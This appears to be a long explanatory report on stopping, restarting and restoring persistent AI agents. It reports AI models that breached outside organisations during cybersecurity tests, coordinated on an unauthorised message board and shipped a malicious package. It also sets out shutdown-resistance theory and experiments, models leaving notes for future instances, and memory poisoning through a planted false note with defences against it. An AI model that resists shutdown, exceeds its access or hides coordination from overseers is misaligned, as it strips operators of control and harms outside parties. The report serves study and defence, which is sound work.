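Two incidents in 2026 affected other organisations. In July, OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during internal cybersecurity tests, according to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also accessed other outside environments.

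OpenAI could stop its own agents, but it didn't control the access they had gained elsewhere. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation to have credentials revoked, and learned that they were already invalid. Hugging Face had therefore acted before OpenAI asked. Revoking the credentials prevented further use, but it couldn't take back any information the agents had already read. Only Hugging Face and the other affected organisations could establish what had changed on their own systems and repair it.

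The agents had also left a large amount of shared text. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a message board that the agents used to coordinate without permission. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

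Stopping all those agents wouldn't remove their messages from the board, and an agent that started later could read them and continue the work. Deleting the board would prevent that but would also destroy evidence. An operator should instead block agents' access to the board and keep a copy for investigators.

The consequences for OpenAI continued long after the agents had stopped. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists incident response as one of the four parts of the company's plan to prevent a recurrence. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing its models without adequate safeguards. A court may order compensation, but it can't reverse the breach.

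The other incident spread through software that strangers installed. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious package from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, was on PyPI, the public index from which Python developers download code, and ran on 15 systems.

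Ending the model's run does nothing to a package already on someone else's computer. Taking the package off the index prevents new downloads from there, but installed copies remain. The owner of each system has to find and remove the package, check what it did and replace any passwords it could have read. The company that ran the test can help by publishing the package's name and warning the owners it can identify.

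## Whether persistence gives an agent reason to avoid shutdown

The purchasing agent would be harder to stop if it resisted. It could have a reason to resist even without fear or a wish to survive. If it has to get 200 valves by Friday and somebody stops it on Wednesday, the valves won't arrive, so avoiding the stop would help it complete the order. Persistent state could make this reason weaker or stronger.

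### Two arguments about persistence

One argument holds that an agent which expects to continue later loses less by stopping:

1. The agent chooses actions by how well they serve some aim.
2. Its notes, checkpoints and permissions survive a stop, and it expects somebody to start it again.
3. A stop therefore costs the aim little more than a delay.
4. Interfering with the stop has costs too, such as wasted effort or closer supervision afterwards.
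5. The agent therefore does better by stopping.

The opposed argument starts from the same surviving records:

1. The agent has the same aim from one session to the next.
2. Its records show which runs people interrupted, and that those runs achieved less.
3. Some of the actions open to it would make interruptions rarer.
4. The agent therefore comes to prefer those actions.

Both claims could be true of the same agent, because the first is about what an agent loses when it is stopped once and the second is about what it can learn from being stopped many times. An agent with no memory can't learn from interruptions, but it also loses all its unfinished work when it stops.

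### How much a pause has to preserve

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, modelled an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent does nothing about the button, its programmers press it with probability *p*. The agent achieves *v* if it keeps running and *c* if it stops. It can also interfere, which lowers the probability of a press by *δ* but reduces what it achieves while running by *χ*. Comparing the two expected values shows that interfering pays when

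*δ*(*v* − *χ* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*χ*

The left side is what the agent gains by staying on more often, and the right side is what it loses by interfering when nobody would have pressed the button.

In the original model, *c* is a reward that the designers attach to shutting down. The same inequality describes a pause if *c* is what the agent can still achieve after it resumes. With *v* = 100, *χ* = 2, *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.3, the right side is 1. If the stop is permanent and *c* = 0, the left side is 29.4, so interfering is clearly better for the agent than stopping. If the agent expects to achieve 90 after resuming, the left side is 2.4 and interfering is better. If it expects to achieve 95, the left side is 0.9 and stopping is better.

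The first argument therefore works only if the agent loses almost nothing by being paused, at least when the penalty for interfering is small. With *χ* at 0.1 instead of 2, the agent would have to expect more than 99.7 after resuming, and it can't expect that if it loses its paused runs on a restart.

Setting *c* too high causes the opposite problem. If the agent achieves more by being stopped, it has a reason to get itself stopped. Soares and colleagues warn that it might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press the button.

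In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines a more general theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. Under six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably choose to prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that objects to tampering itself.

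Thorstad also objects to inferring an agent's overall behaviour from one of its goals. Staying on might help the purchasing agent get its valves but conflict with doing what the buyer asks, and we can't tell which goal will prevail just from knowing that survival serves one of them. The objection applies to both arguments about persistence, since each assumes a single aim. Agents may still resist shutdown, depending on what their goals are and how much weight each one has.

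### What a corrigible agent has to do

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. For the shutdown button, they want the agent's goals to meet five conditions:

- The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It doesn't try to prevent the press.
- It doesn't press the button itself or try to cause a press.
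- It creates sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

They knew of no design that met all five. One candidate, making *c* equal to *v*, leaves the agent indifferent to the button, so it has no particular reason to keep the button working or to make sure that the sub-agents it creates will stop.

The fourth condition matters most for an agent with persistent state. The purchasing agent could obey a stop command immediately while the sub-agent that follows up on deliveries keeps running. Arguably the purchasing agent's own next session is a successor too, because the notes it writes today help determine what that session does. If it wrote "finish urgent orders before responding to stop requests", tomorrow's session would not stop immediately when asked, even if today's session did.

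Obedience also isn't enough if stopping itself does harm. The agent has to work so that it leaves things in an acceptable state whenever someone stops it. It should prepare for an instruction to stop without trying to influence whether the instruction comes. For example, it could keep a list of finished orders during a long price update. An agent that is merely indifferent to being stopped might not prepare.

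### How a learning system comes to avoid interruptions

The second argument is most exact in reinforcement learning, where a system adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. As an unintended result, the robot may learn to stay indoors.

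For example, a delivery robot can take route A, worth 10, or route B, worth 7. Half the time, an operator makes the robot turn back halfway along route A, and it earns nothing. Nobody interrupts it on route B.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate how much reward will follow from action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they update the table:

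Q-learning: *Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Sarsa: *Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next situation, *α* is how far one experience moves the estimate, and *γ*, which is 1 in this example, is the weight on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, whatever the robot does there, while Sarsa uses the action the robot takes, even if the operator forced it.

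The best action halfway along route A is to carry on, which is worth 10. Q-learning's estimate for route A therefore stays at 10 even after the operator has turned the robot back many times, and the robot keeps choosing it. Sarsa uses 10 on half of the trips and 0 on the other half, so its estimate settles around 5 and the robot switches to route B. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a variant called Safe Sarsa, which updates on an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one, so the estimate for route A is 10 again.

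They call a learning system safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa have this property, and that Sarsa doesn't, under the following conditions:

- There are finitely many situations, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace (they add up to infinity, but their squares don't).
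- The agent keeps trying every action in every situation, while its own policy comes to choose the action with the highest estimate.
- An interruption replaces the agent's action for a time. The probability that a command to interrupt takes effect starts below 1 and rises towards 1.

The last condition is awkward for a safety measure, because the stop button has to fail sometimes while the agent is learning. If the button always worked in some situation, the agent might never learn what its own choice there would have led to. The theorem also applies only in the limit of endless learning, so an agent could avoid interruptions for a while before then. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without a table of values, can easily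 have the property. When developers train language models by reinforcement, they mostly use these methods.

The effect depends on learning that survives the interruption. With *α* at 0.1, one forced return lowers Sarsa's estimate for route A from 10 to 9, and four in a row lower it to about 6.6, below route B's. If every interruption also reset the table to its starting values, the estimate would return to 10 each time and the robot would never switch.

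The purchasing agent has no such table, and its weights don't change unless the provider trains on its sessions, but its notes could have a similar effect. If the agent records how each order turned out, and the buyer often stops orders from Harlan, the notes will show that about half of the Harlan orders fail. That figure counts interruptions as part of the result, as Sarsa does, and a later session might use it to favour suppliers that the buyer watches less closely. Leaving interrupted runs out of the notes isn't a reliable fix. Orseau and Armstrong point out that removing them from the data is likely to introduce its own bias.

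The agent may also have no record of the interruption. After a SIGKILL, the run resumes from an earlier checkpoint, and unless the harness or a person adds a note, the only trace may be a gap between two timestamps. The second premise of the second argument is therefore false for some agents with much persistent state.

Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions for future work. Their example is an agent that someone stops for an hour at 2am every night. That agent should prepare for the stop by finishing or securing its tasks beforehand, so training it to act as if no interruption will come would be the wrong solution.

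### Whether the agent's aims last

A language-model agent gets much of its aim from text that the harness supplies, so the aim lasts only as long as the harness keeps supplying that text. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking* (2026) reconstructs an incident in which a persistent agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 lost the character its operator had given it. In the experiment, the harness supplied the character's instructions either on every turn or only at the start of the session, followed by varying numbers of scheduled check-ins. The agent could stop playing the character but still remember having played it. The experiment tested names and roles, not goals, but it shows that an agent's records can outlast the instructions that gave them their purpose.

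An agent may not need a lasting aim to avoid shutdown. In the comments on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one reader argued that each new session could work out that staying on helps with whatever goal it has just received. One of the researchers replied that if goals come from each session's instructions, operators can add an overriding rule there, which makes the problem much easier. The reader's point weakens the first premise of the second argument but doesn't refute its conclusion, since a series of sessions with different aims could all resist shutdown. Each session could still learn from earlier sessions' notes how past shutdowns had gone. In May 2025, testers reported that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 had left notes for later instances of itself.

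The first argument has a similar difficulty with the word "continue". An agent restarted from its notes has continued in one sense, but the original process has ended. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to: the weights, the running process, the model's family, its goal or its preferences. For each meaning of "I", they used 1,200 short dialogues that expressed no preferences, intentions or value judgements. They then presented proposals to end one of these things and recorded how often the model rejected them.

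Every version became more likely to reject the end of whatever it had learned to call "I". The increase was 52 percentage points for the version that identified with its running process, 45 for weights, 27 for family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. The versions mostly became less resistant to other changes.

In another scenario, a maintainer proposed to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to a substitute. The substitute was either an identical deployment, with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, or an unrelated model. Approval rates, in per cent, were:

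| What the model learned to call "I" | Identical substitute | Unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 47 | 58 |
| Weights | 74 | 18 |
| Family | 74 | 28 |
| Goal | 95 | 52 |

For the trained versions, this supports the first argument, because they accepted a shutdown far more readily when something they counted as themselves would remain. The untrained models approved slightly less often when the substitute was identical, so the prospect of continuing elsewhere didn't make them more willing to stop. The models only chose among labelled options, and nobody has shown that they would act the same way with real tools. Even so, operators can't assume that telling a model without this training about its backup will make it more cooperative.

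### What shutdown experiments found

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user instructed the models to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction cut its rate to 2 per cent.

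The DeepMind team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter measure that counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs with the original instructions, in 84 per cent when the instructions told it in advance to allow a shutdown, and in 100 per cent when they made clear that shutdown took precedence over the task. With that clarification, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reproduced o4-mini's resistance under the original instructions and found none in 100 runs with the clarified ones.

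These results suggest that the models were trying to finish the maths. When the DeepMind team asked for the shutdown only after the task was complete, all three models complied every time. Gemini's reasoning also often included speculation that the setup was a trick or a puzzle. The team concludes that the environment provides little evidence of a drive for self-preservation, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference.

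Few experiments varied whether the model would run again. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that models in Palisade's tests resisted shutdown more when the prompt included "You will never run again". The DeepMind team told models that the machine would be wiped and a newer model would replace them, and compliance stayed at 100 per cent. These findings may not conflict. The DeepMind team's instructions had already produced full compliance, so a small effect of permanence would have been hard to detect. Palisade's phrase is also dramatic, and its tone could have influenced the models as much as its meaning. A better test would keep the tone and instructions constant and tell the agent either that it would resume with its notes or that somebody would delete them.

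*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that were trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving, then tested in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. The training taught them to object that a shutdown would lose accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. Good checkpoints and notes would save much of this, so persistence could remove the losses that such a model objects to. But the objections were in the training data, so they don't show what a model without this training would say.

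Thorstad lists several reasons not to infer catastrophic risk from Palisade's results, including that they came from a single harmless task and that most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from Grok 4. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment from October 2026 that addresses some of these objections. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections of software work, with six kinds of request and ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

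Across all models, agents failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one collection of coding problems, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and others with a false shutdown request hidden in a file or query result that the agent read. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

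| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped on a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

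When agents could not check who sent a shutdown request, some ignored their operator and others obeyed a stranger. Doubt about the sender explains some apparent resistance, but not all of it, because in the developer sessions 61 per cent of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason agents gave for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious (39 per cent of failures). Most of these cases came from Qwen, and few involved the signature check. Other agents wrote that the task came first (22 per cent) or that they had nearly finished (5 per cent). In the developer sessions, those two task-related reasons together accounted for about a third of the failures. In one test, Kimi confirmed that a request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because its completed fix was "unsubmitted". A request saying somebody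 had cancelled the task produced the fewest failures in all three collections. This fits the task-related reasons, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. It also suggests that saving an agent's work before a stop might help, although the experiment didn't test that.

An agent's stated reasons don't prove what caused its behaviour, and in about half of the failures on the coding problems the agent gave no reason. The tests also measured only how an agent responded after it received a request. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent which manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant. The second argument about persistence predicts that an agent would learn this kind of avoidance over many sessions, and these tests can't detect it.

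Reviews of the wider evidence draw cautious conclusions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found two studies of self-preservation and rated their combined evidence as weakly positive. In one of them, the model could preserve its goal only by taking a harmful action, so it may simply have been solving the problem it was given. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that nobody knows how often agents resist shutdown in real use. It cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the least common motives for misbehaviour. The rate was roughly 16 per cent, well below the rates in high-pressure tests.

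### Keeping the weights of retired models

AI companies regularly withdraw old models, and could delete the weights when they do. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits Anthropic to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences the model expresses, but doesn't promise to act on them.

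Anthropic gives four reasons for making a model's retirement less final. It might reduce a safety risk, because some Claude models took harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Most speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement wouldn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means and misbehaved only when the scenario left it no ethical option.

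A preserved model doesn't necessarily keep running, because the cost of serving models to the public grows roughly in line with their number. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says that paying users of its website can still use the model and that others can request access. It doesn't promise to do this for later models. Opus 3 also asked for a place to publish its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter.

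The safety reason is a version of the first argument, with weights in place of notes. It helps only if the model values the survival of its weights. If an agent's aim is to get valves by Friday, keeping its weights in Anthropic's storage doesn't help it get them, so the value of stopping hardly changes. In Hao and Ho's experiment, models that had learned to identify with their weights were much more willing to stop when the same weights survived elsewhere, but models without that training weren't. Neither of Anthropic's announcements reports a test of whether knowing about the commitment changes how Claude responds to retirement.

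*Model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's policy of keeping model weights, considers the policy a good precedent but doubts that it does much directly. *On model weight preservation* raises a more serious objection. If Anthropic had to shut down a model because it could help to build biological weapons or break into computer systems, someone could steal the preserved copy, or the model or a related one could smuggle it out. The essay holds that the company should break its promise in that case. Keeping the weights might make a model slightly more willing to stop, but it also makes it possible to start the model again.

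## Restoring an agent to a known state

Operators restarted faulty programs long before AI agents existed, and this usually helped. Whether restarting helps an agent depends on where the fault is.

### Why a restart repairs ordinary programs

A program that runs for weeks often gets slower and less reliable. It may keep requesting memory without releasing it, or leave files locked after finishing with them. In *Software Rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues proposed restarting such programs before they fail. In their model, a program moves from a robust state to one where failure is likely, and then fails. A planned restart returns it to the robust state at a time when the interruption does little harm.

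Candea and Fox's *Crash-Only Software* (2003) proposes programs with no separate shutdown procedure. The only way to stop one is to crash it, and the only way to start one is to run its recovery code. The program keeps all its important data in separate, dedicated stores, so a crash at any moment should lose none of it.

Proactive recovery also protects against attackers. Castro and Liskov (2000) described a service that runs as several copies and works correctly as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty within a short period. Each copy regularly restarts from software that an attacker can't alter and gets new cryptographic keys. It then compares its stored data with the other copies' data and replaces whatever is wrong. An attacker who breaks into one copy this week and another next week gains little, because the first copy has been restored by then.

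These methods assume that the restart discards the fault or that correct data survives somewhere else. The false line about Marlow in the purchasing agent's notes breaks that assumption. The line survives the restart because the notes file does, and a crash-only design would protect that file better. Running four copies of the agent might not help, since all four could read Marlow's catalogue and save the same claim. If three did, the majority would overwrite the one correct copy.

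A restart repairs an agent whose process has run out of memory, or one that has read a hostile email and saved nothing from it. To find out whether a restart would fix its agent, the firm can run the agent several times with its notes and several times without them in a test copy of the purchasing system, reporting low valve stock each time. If the agent orders from Marlow only when it has the notes, restarting it won't help.

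### Four remedies for one false note

Suppose the agent saved the false line on 3 September after reading the catalogue. On 10 September it also saved the buyer's instruction not to order from Harlan until the two firms had settled a disputed invoice. On 30 September it condensed its notes into a monthly summary that listed Marlow as a trusted valve supplier. By the time the buyer noticed on 7 October, the agent had placed two orders with Marlow. Every night, the firm had saved a snapshot, which is a copy of the agent's stored state.

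| Remedy | What it repairs | What it loses | What the operator must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Faults in the process or context, but not the note or the summary | The unsaved mail queue and any approval given for that session only | That the fault isn't in stored state |
| Clean start | The note and the summary, if it covers every store | The Harlan instruction, all other corrections and any pending approvals | Every place where the agent keeps state, and a baseline that is safe to load |
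| Rollback to 2 September | The note and everything the agent saved after it | Five weeks of notes, including the Harlan instruction | When the false claim first arrived, and which stores the snapshot covers |
| Selective removal | The note and whatever the agent derived from it | Very little, if the records are accurate | Which items came from the note |

None of these cancels the two orders, which the firm has to settle with Marlow.

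To roll back the agent's notes, the operator needs the last snapshot without the unwanted line, and can find it by checking the middle snapshot and repeatedly halving the range. With 35 nightly snapshots, this takes at most six checks, provided the line stayed in the notes after it first appeared. The operator shouldn't roll back the order database too, because its orders are real. If the snapshot also contains the agent's list of answered mail, restoring that list may make the agent answer five weeks of mail again.

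After a rollback, the firm can go through the later notes and put back the ones it trusts. This takes about as much judgement as selective removal, but overlooking a note after a rollback loses useful information, while overlooking one during selective removal leaves a false claim in place. Rollback or a clean start is therefore probably better when an attacker may have planted many notes, and selective removal is probably better when the firm knows of one bad note and can trace what came from it.

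### Finding the memory that changed the agent's behaviour

The most suspicious memory isn't always the one that caused the problem. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories, including an odd-looking one that is harmless and a routine-looking one that contains an attacker's payment address.

Their method tests one memory at a time. It returns the agent to its saved state just before an action and lets it finish the task with all its memories. It then starts again from the same point after a language model has rewritten one memory, removing the suspected harmful part and keeping the useful facts. The method checks for four differences between the two runs:

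- The agent's next action changes.
- An attack that succeeded before no longer does.
- A policy violation disappears.
- A task that failed before now succeeds.

The researchers repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result, because an agent's output varies. With four memories, this takes 15 runs, three with the original memories and twelve with one memory rewritten. An operator could do this many runs after an incident, but would need a test copy of the purchasing system so that the replays don't place real orders.

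Fifteen runs before every action would be too slow, so Pan and colleagues trained a small model on the results to predict which memories would cause such differences. This detector found 55 to 73 per cent of the harmful memories across three benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and the detector set to wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless memories. Claude Opus 5, given the same information and a few examples, found 40 to 56 per cent.

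These rates are too low to justify deleting every flagged memory. On the hardest benchmark, about 41 of every 1,000 memories were harmful. The detector would flag about 23 of those and 96 of the 959 harmless ones, so roughly four out of five flagged memories would be harmless. DriftGuard limits the damage from these mistakes by rewriting flagged memories instead of deleting them. In separate tests of this defence, attacks succeeded 3 to 6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 77 per cent without it. The agents also completed more of their tasks, and the defence added about 1.5 seconds to each task.

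The researchers acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses interactions between memories, and that they can't guarantee safety against new kinds of attack. The first limitation affects the purchasing agent. Its original note and its monthly summary both recommend Marlow, so the agent may still order from Marlow if only one is removed. The test would then wrongly indicate that neither memory was responsible. To avoid this, the operator would have to change both together, which requires knowing that the summary came from the note.

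### Removing a note and what came from it

With a record of where each item came from (its provenance), the operator could see that the line about Marlow came from a catalogue page on 3 September, and that the monthly summary drew on that line and nine other notes. The operator could then follow these links from the line to the summary, any saved ordering procedure and the two orders.

Deleting only the original line leaves any summary or copy of it in place. A summary is new text, so it doesn't change when one of its sources is deleted. A vector store has its own copy of the passage, which stays until somebody removes it or rebuilds the index. Ding and colleagues cite MEME, a 2026 benchmark that tests whether updating or deleting an entry in a memory system also changes the entries that depend on it. Existing systems scored 3 per cent on one of its tasks and 1 per cent on another.

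They also describe a repair procedure by Zhao and others (2026) that addresses this. It first withdraws everything derived from the bad item, then rebuilds each derived item from the remaining sources and checks it before making it available again. The purchasing agent could not use its monthly summary until the software had rewritten it from the nine sound notes. If the software rebuilt the summary before withdrawing the old one, the nightly job could order from Marlow in the meantime.

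This works only if the system has kept the links. If the monthly tidy-up discarded them, the operator can still search for "Marlow", but the search won't find a line such as "use the usual valve supplier". In another study that Ding and colleagues cite, a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source did worse than an empty one. Saving the source first solved the problem.

The firm should copy the notes, summaries, indexes and logs before it deletes or rolls back anything. Investigators can use the false line and its date to find out how the line got there and which orders to review. The copy also lets the operator restore an item deleted by mistake. It must be stored where no agent can read it, or a later search could bring the false claim back.

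Keeping evidence can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. Ding and colleagues point out that a log that can't be changed is good for audits, but data in it can't be deleted on request. The firm therefore has to limit who can open the copy and decide when to destroy it.

### Discarding the container safely

A false note may not be the only damage. If hostile code has altered files in the container, the firm should replace the container too, but it has to do so without losing unfinished work. TenonAgent, the runtime that discards idle sandboxes to save memory, provides a tested procedure. Zhang and colleagues allow it to discard a sandbox only if the agent's work meets four conditions:

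- A controller outside the sandbox holds the conversation and the record of progress.
- Each action runs as a new process and doesn't depend on a program that an earlier action left running.
- All files that later actions need are in designated directories.
- The last action and every process it started have ended, and the controller has recorded the result.

TenonAgent then blocks new actions, checks these conditions and copies the designated directories to durable storage. It commits a record that links the copied files to the completed action and to the sandbox's configuration. It destroys the sandbox only after committing this record. If a later rebuild fails, TenonAgent keeps the agent blocked and retries from the saved record, so the agent never continues with incomplete state.

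In tests with live agents, 93.4 per cent of the points between actions met the conditions on SWE-bench, a set of software tasks, and all of them did on a set of scientific tasks. Discarding and rebuilding a sandbox added an average of about two seconds each time on the software tasks and about four on the scientific ones, with no visible loss of accuracy. An agent that depends on a background server or an open connection wouldn't meet the conditions.

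TenonAgent restores the saved files, so it would also restore any false notes in them. To repair the agent, a firm could follow the same procedure but load a checked version of the notes into the new container.

### What tests show about recovery

Ding and colleagues' survey of 435 works includes 27 on rollback, all from 2025 or later. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded after stored state had become corrupted, or what resources it required. They cover three different operations: restoring a stored fact, undoing a partly finished task, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. The last is the rarest and the most important, because changing the agent's own memory cannot reverse a payment.

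The count of 27 works covering rollback is approximate. When a second person classified 236 of the works, the two classifiers agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as covering rollback. But this disagreement couldn't explain the gap between 27 and the 269 works that dealt with retrieving stored information.

Ding and colleagues also ran a small pilot of a test called AOEP-v0, which scores how a system manages its stored state. Its nine scenarios include events such as a restart, a deletion request, a withdrawn permission or a planted instruction. The system receives the events one at a time and then answers neutral questions about its state. A fixed program checks whether the system met 15 duties, such as recording a deletion or blocking an action whose permission has lapsed. The program also runs 41 checks for leaks, such as a deleted value that still appears.

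| System | Duties met, out of 15 | Leak checks passed, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the test's rules directly | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Each of three stores that keep the full text of events | 7 | 40 |
| A reimplementation of Mem0's method, which stores extracted facts | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 | 3 | 36 |

The three full-text stores find information in different ways but got identical scores. They met duties that required only recall, such as showing that a value had been deleted. They failed to report which permissions were current, to flag conflicting instructions or to log a rollback, because they had no fields for this information. Mem0 did worse because its fact extraction discarded some information that the full-text stores kept. In one scenario, it returned a billing address that the user had deleted.

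The test partly guarantees this result because it requires information the stores weren't designed to hold. Ding and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the missing fields added to an ordinary store, and they say somebody should do so before drawing stronger conclusions. The models that answered the questions from these stores were also small (3 to 8 billion parameters). The pilot therefore identifies records a recoverable agent needs, but it doesn't show that memory products in general can't provide them.

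### Agents that keep nothing by default

The system with no memory passed every leak check because it had nothing to leak. If the purchasing agent had kept nothing between sessions, Marlow's false claim would have lasted one session at most. A restart would also have returned the agent to the state the firm tested in January, with empty notes.

The agent might not lose much ability either. Ding and colleagues cite a study of web tasks in which an agent without memory matched or beat agents with it, once the researchers counted the extra text that the memories used. An audit of 2,050 memory entries from real use also found that the system had created 96 per cent of them without the user's authorisation.

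But the system with no memory met none of the 15 duties. A purchasing agent without memory would forget by its next session that the buyer had told it not to order from Harlan. It would forget corrections and repeat the same mistakes. It would also lose track of approvals, so it might ask for the same one twice or not know that the buyer had refused.

The firm can avoid most of these losses without giving the agent a memory. The buyer can block Harlan in the purchasing system, and the firm can keep approvals and the list of approved suppliers there for the agent to look up each time. Somebody could still enter a false supplier, but such a database usually has access controls, a history of changes and a person responsible for it. The firm can then limit the agent's own notes to remarks like "ships late in August", which do little harm if wrong or missing. This arrangement suits purchasing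 better than a months-long research project, where much of the useful state is unfinished work that has nowhere else to be stored.

### A checklist for restarting the agent

The checklist assumes that the firm has already stopped the agent and its delegated work and withdrawn its credentials.

| What the firm checks | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It has preserved the records | Hashes of the copies match the originals, and the agent's account can't open the copies |
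| It has found the fault | The agent orders from Marlow in test runs with the suspect items and not in runs without them |
| It has closed the route by which the note arrived | A test session reads the catalogue page again and saves no claim about approval |
| It has found the derived items | Provenance links, and searches of summaries, indexes and procedures for every name that Marlow uses |
| It has removed or rebuilt them | Differently worded queries to each store return no trace of the claim |
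| Protective state is still there | The Harlan instruction is in the notes, or the purchasing system rejects a test order |
| Records match the outside world | Suppliers' confirmations agree with the order database, and used approvals are marked as used |
| It knows which software will run | The image digest, model snapshot and tool descriptions match the versions in the new tests |
| The agent behaves acceptably | Results of tests run on the restored state |
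| Somebody has approved its return | A signed decision that names the permissions and the date of the next review |

The firm should run the behaviour tests before it issues a new token, using the restored notes and a test copy of the purchasing system. The tests should include the situation that led to the bad orders. If the agent avoids Marlow in all 60 independent runs of that situation, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate there is below about 5 per cent. The tests should also cover ordinary purchases and the approval limit, because the repair may have removed a note the agent needed for other tasks.

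Even then, the firm doesn't have to return all the agent's authority at once. The first token could allow it only to draft orders for the buyer to release, and a later one could let it place small orders. If Marlow appears in a draft, the buyer can delete it, and the firm can use the preserved records to find what the repair missed.
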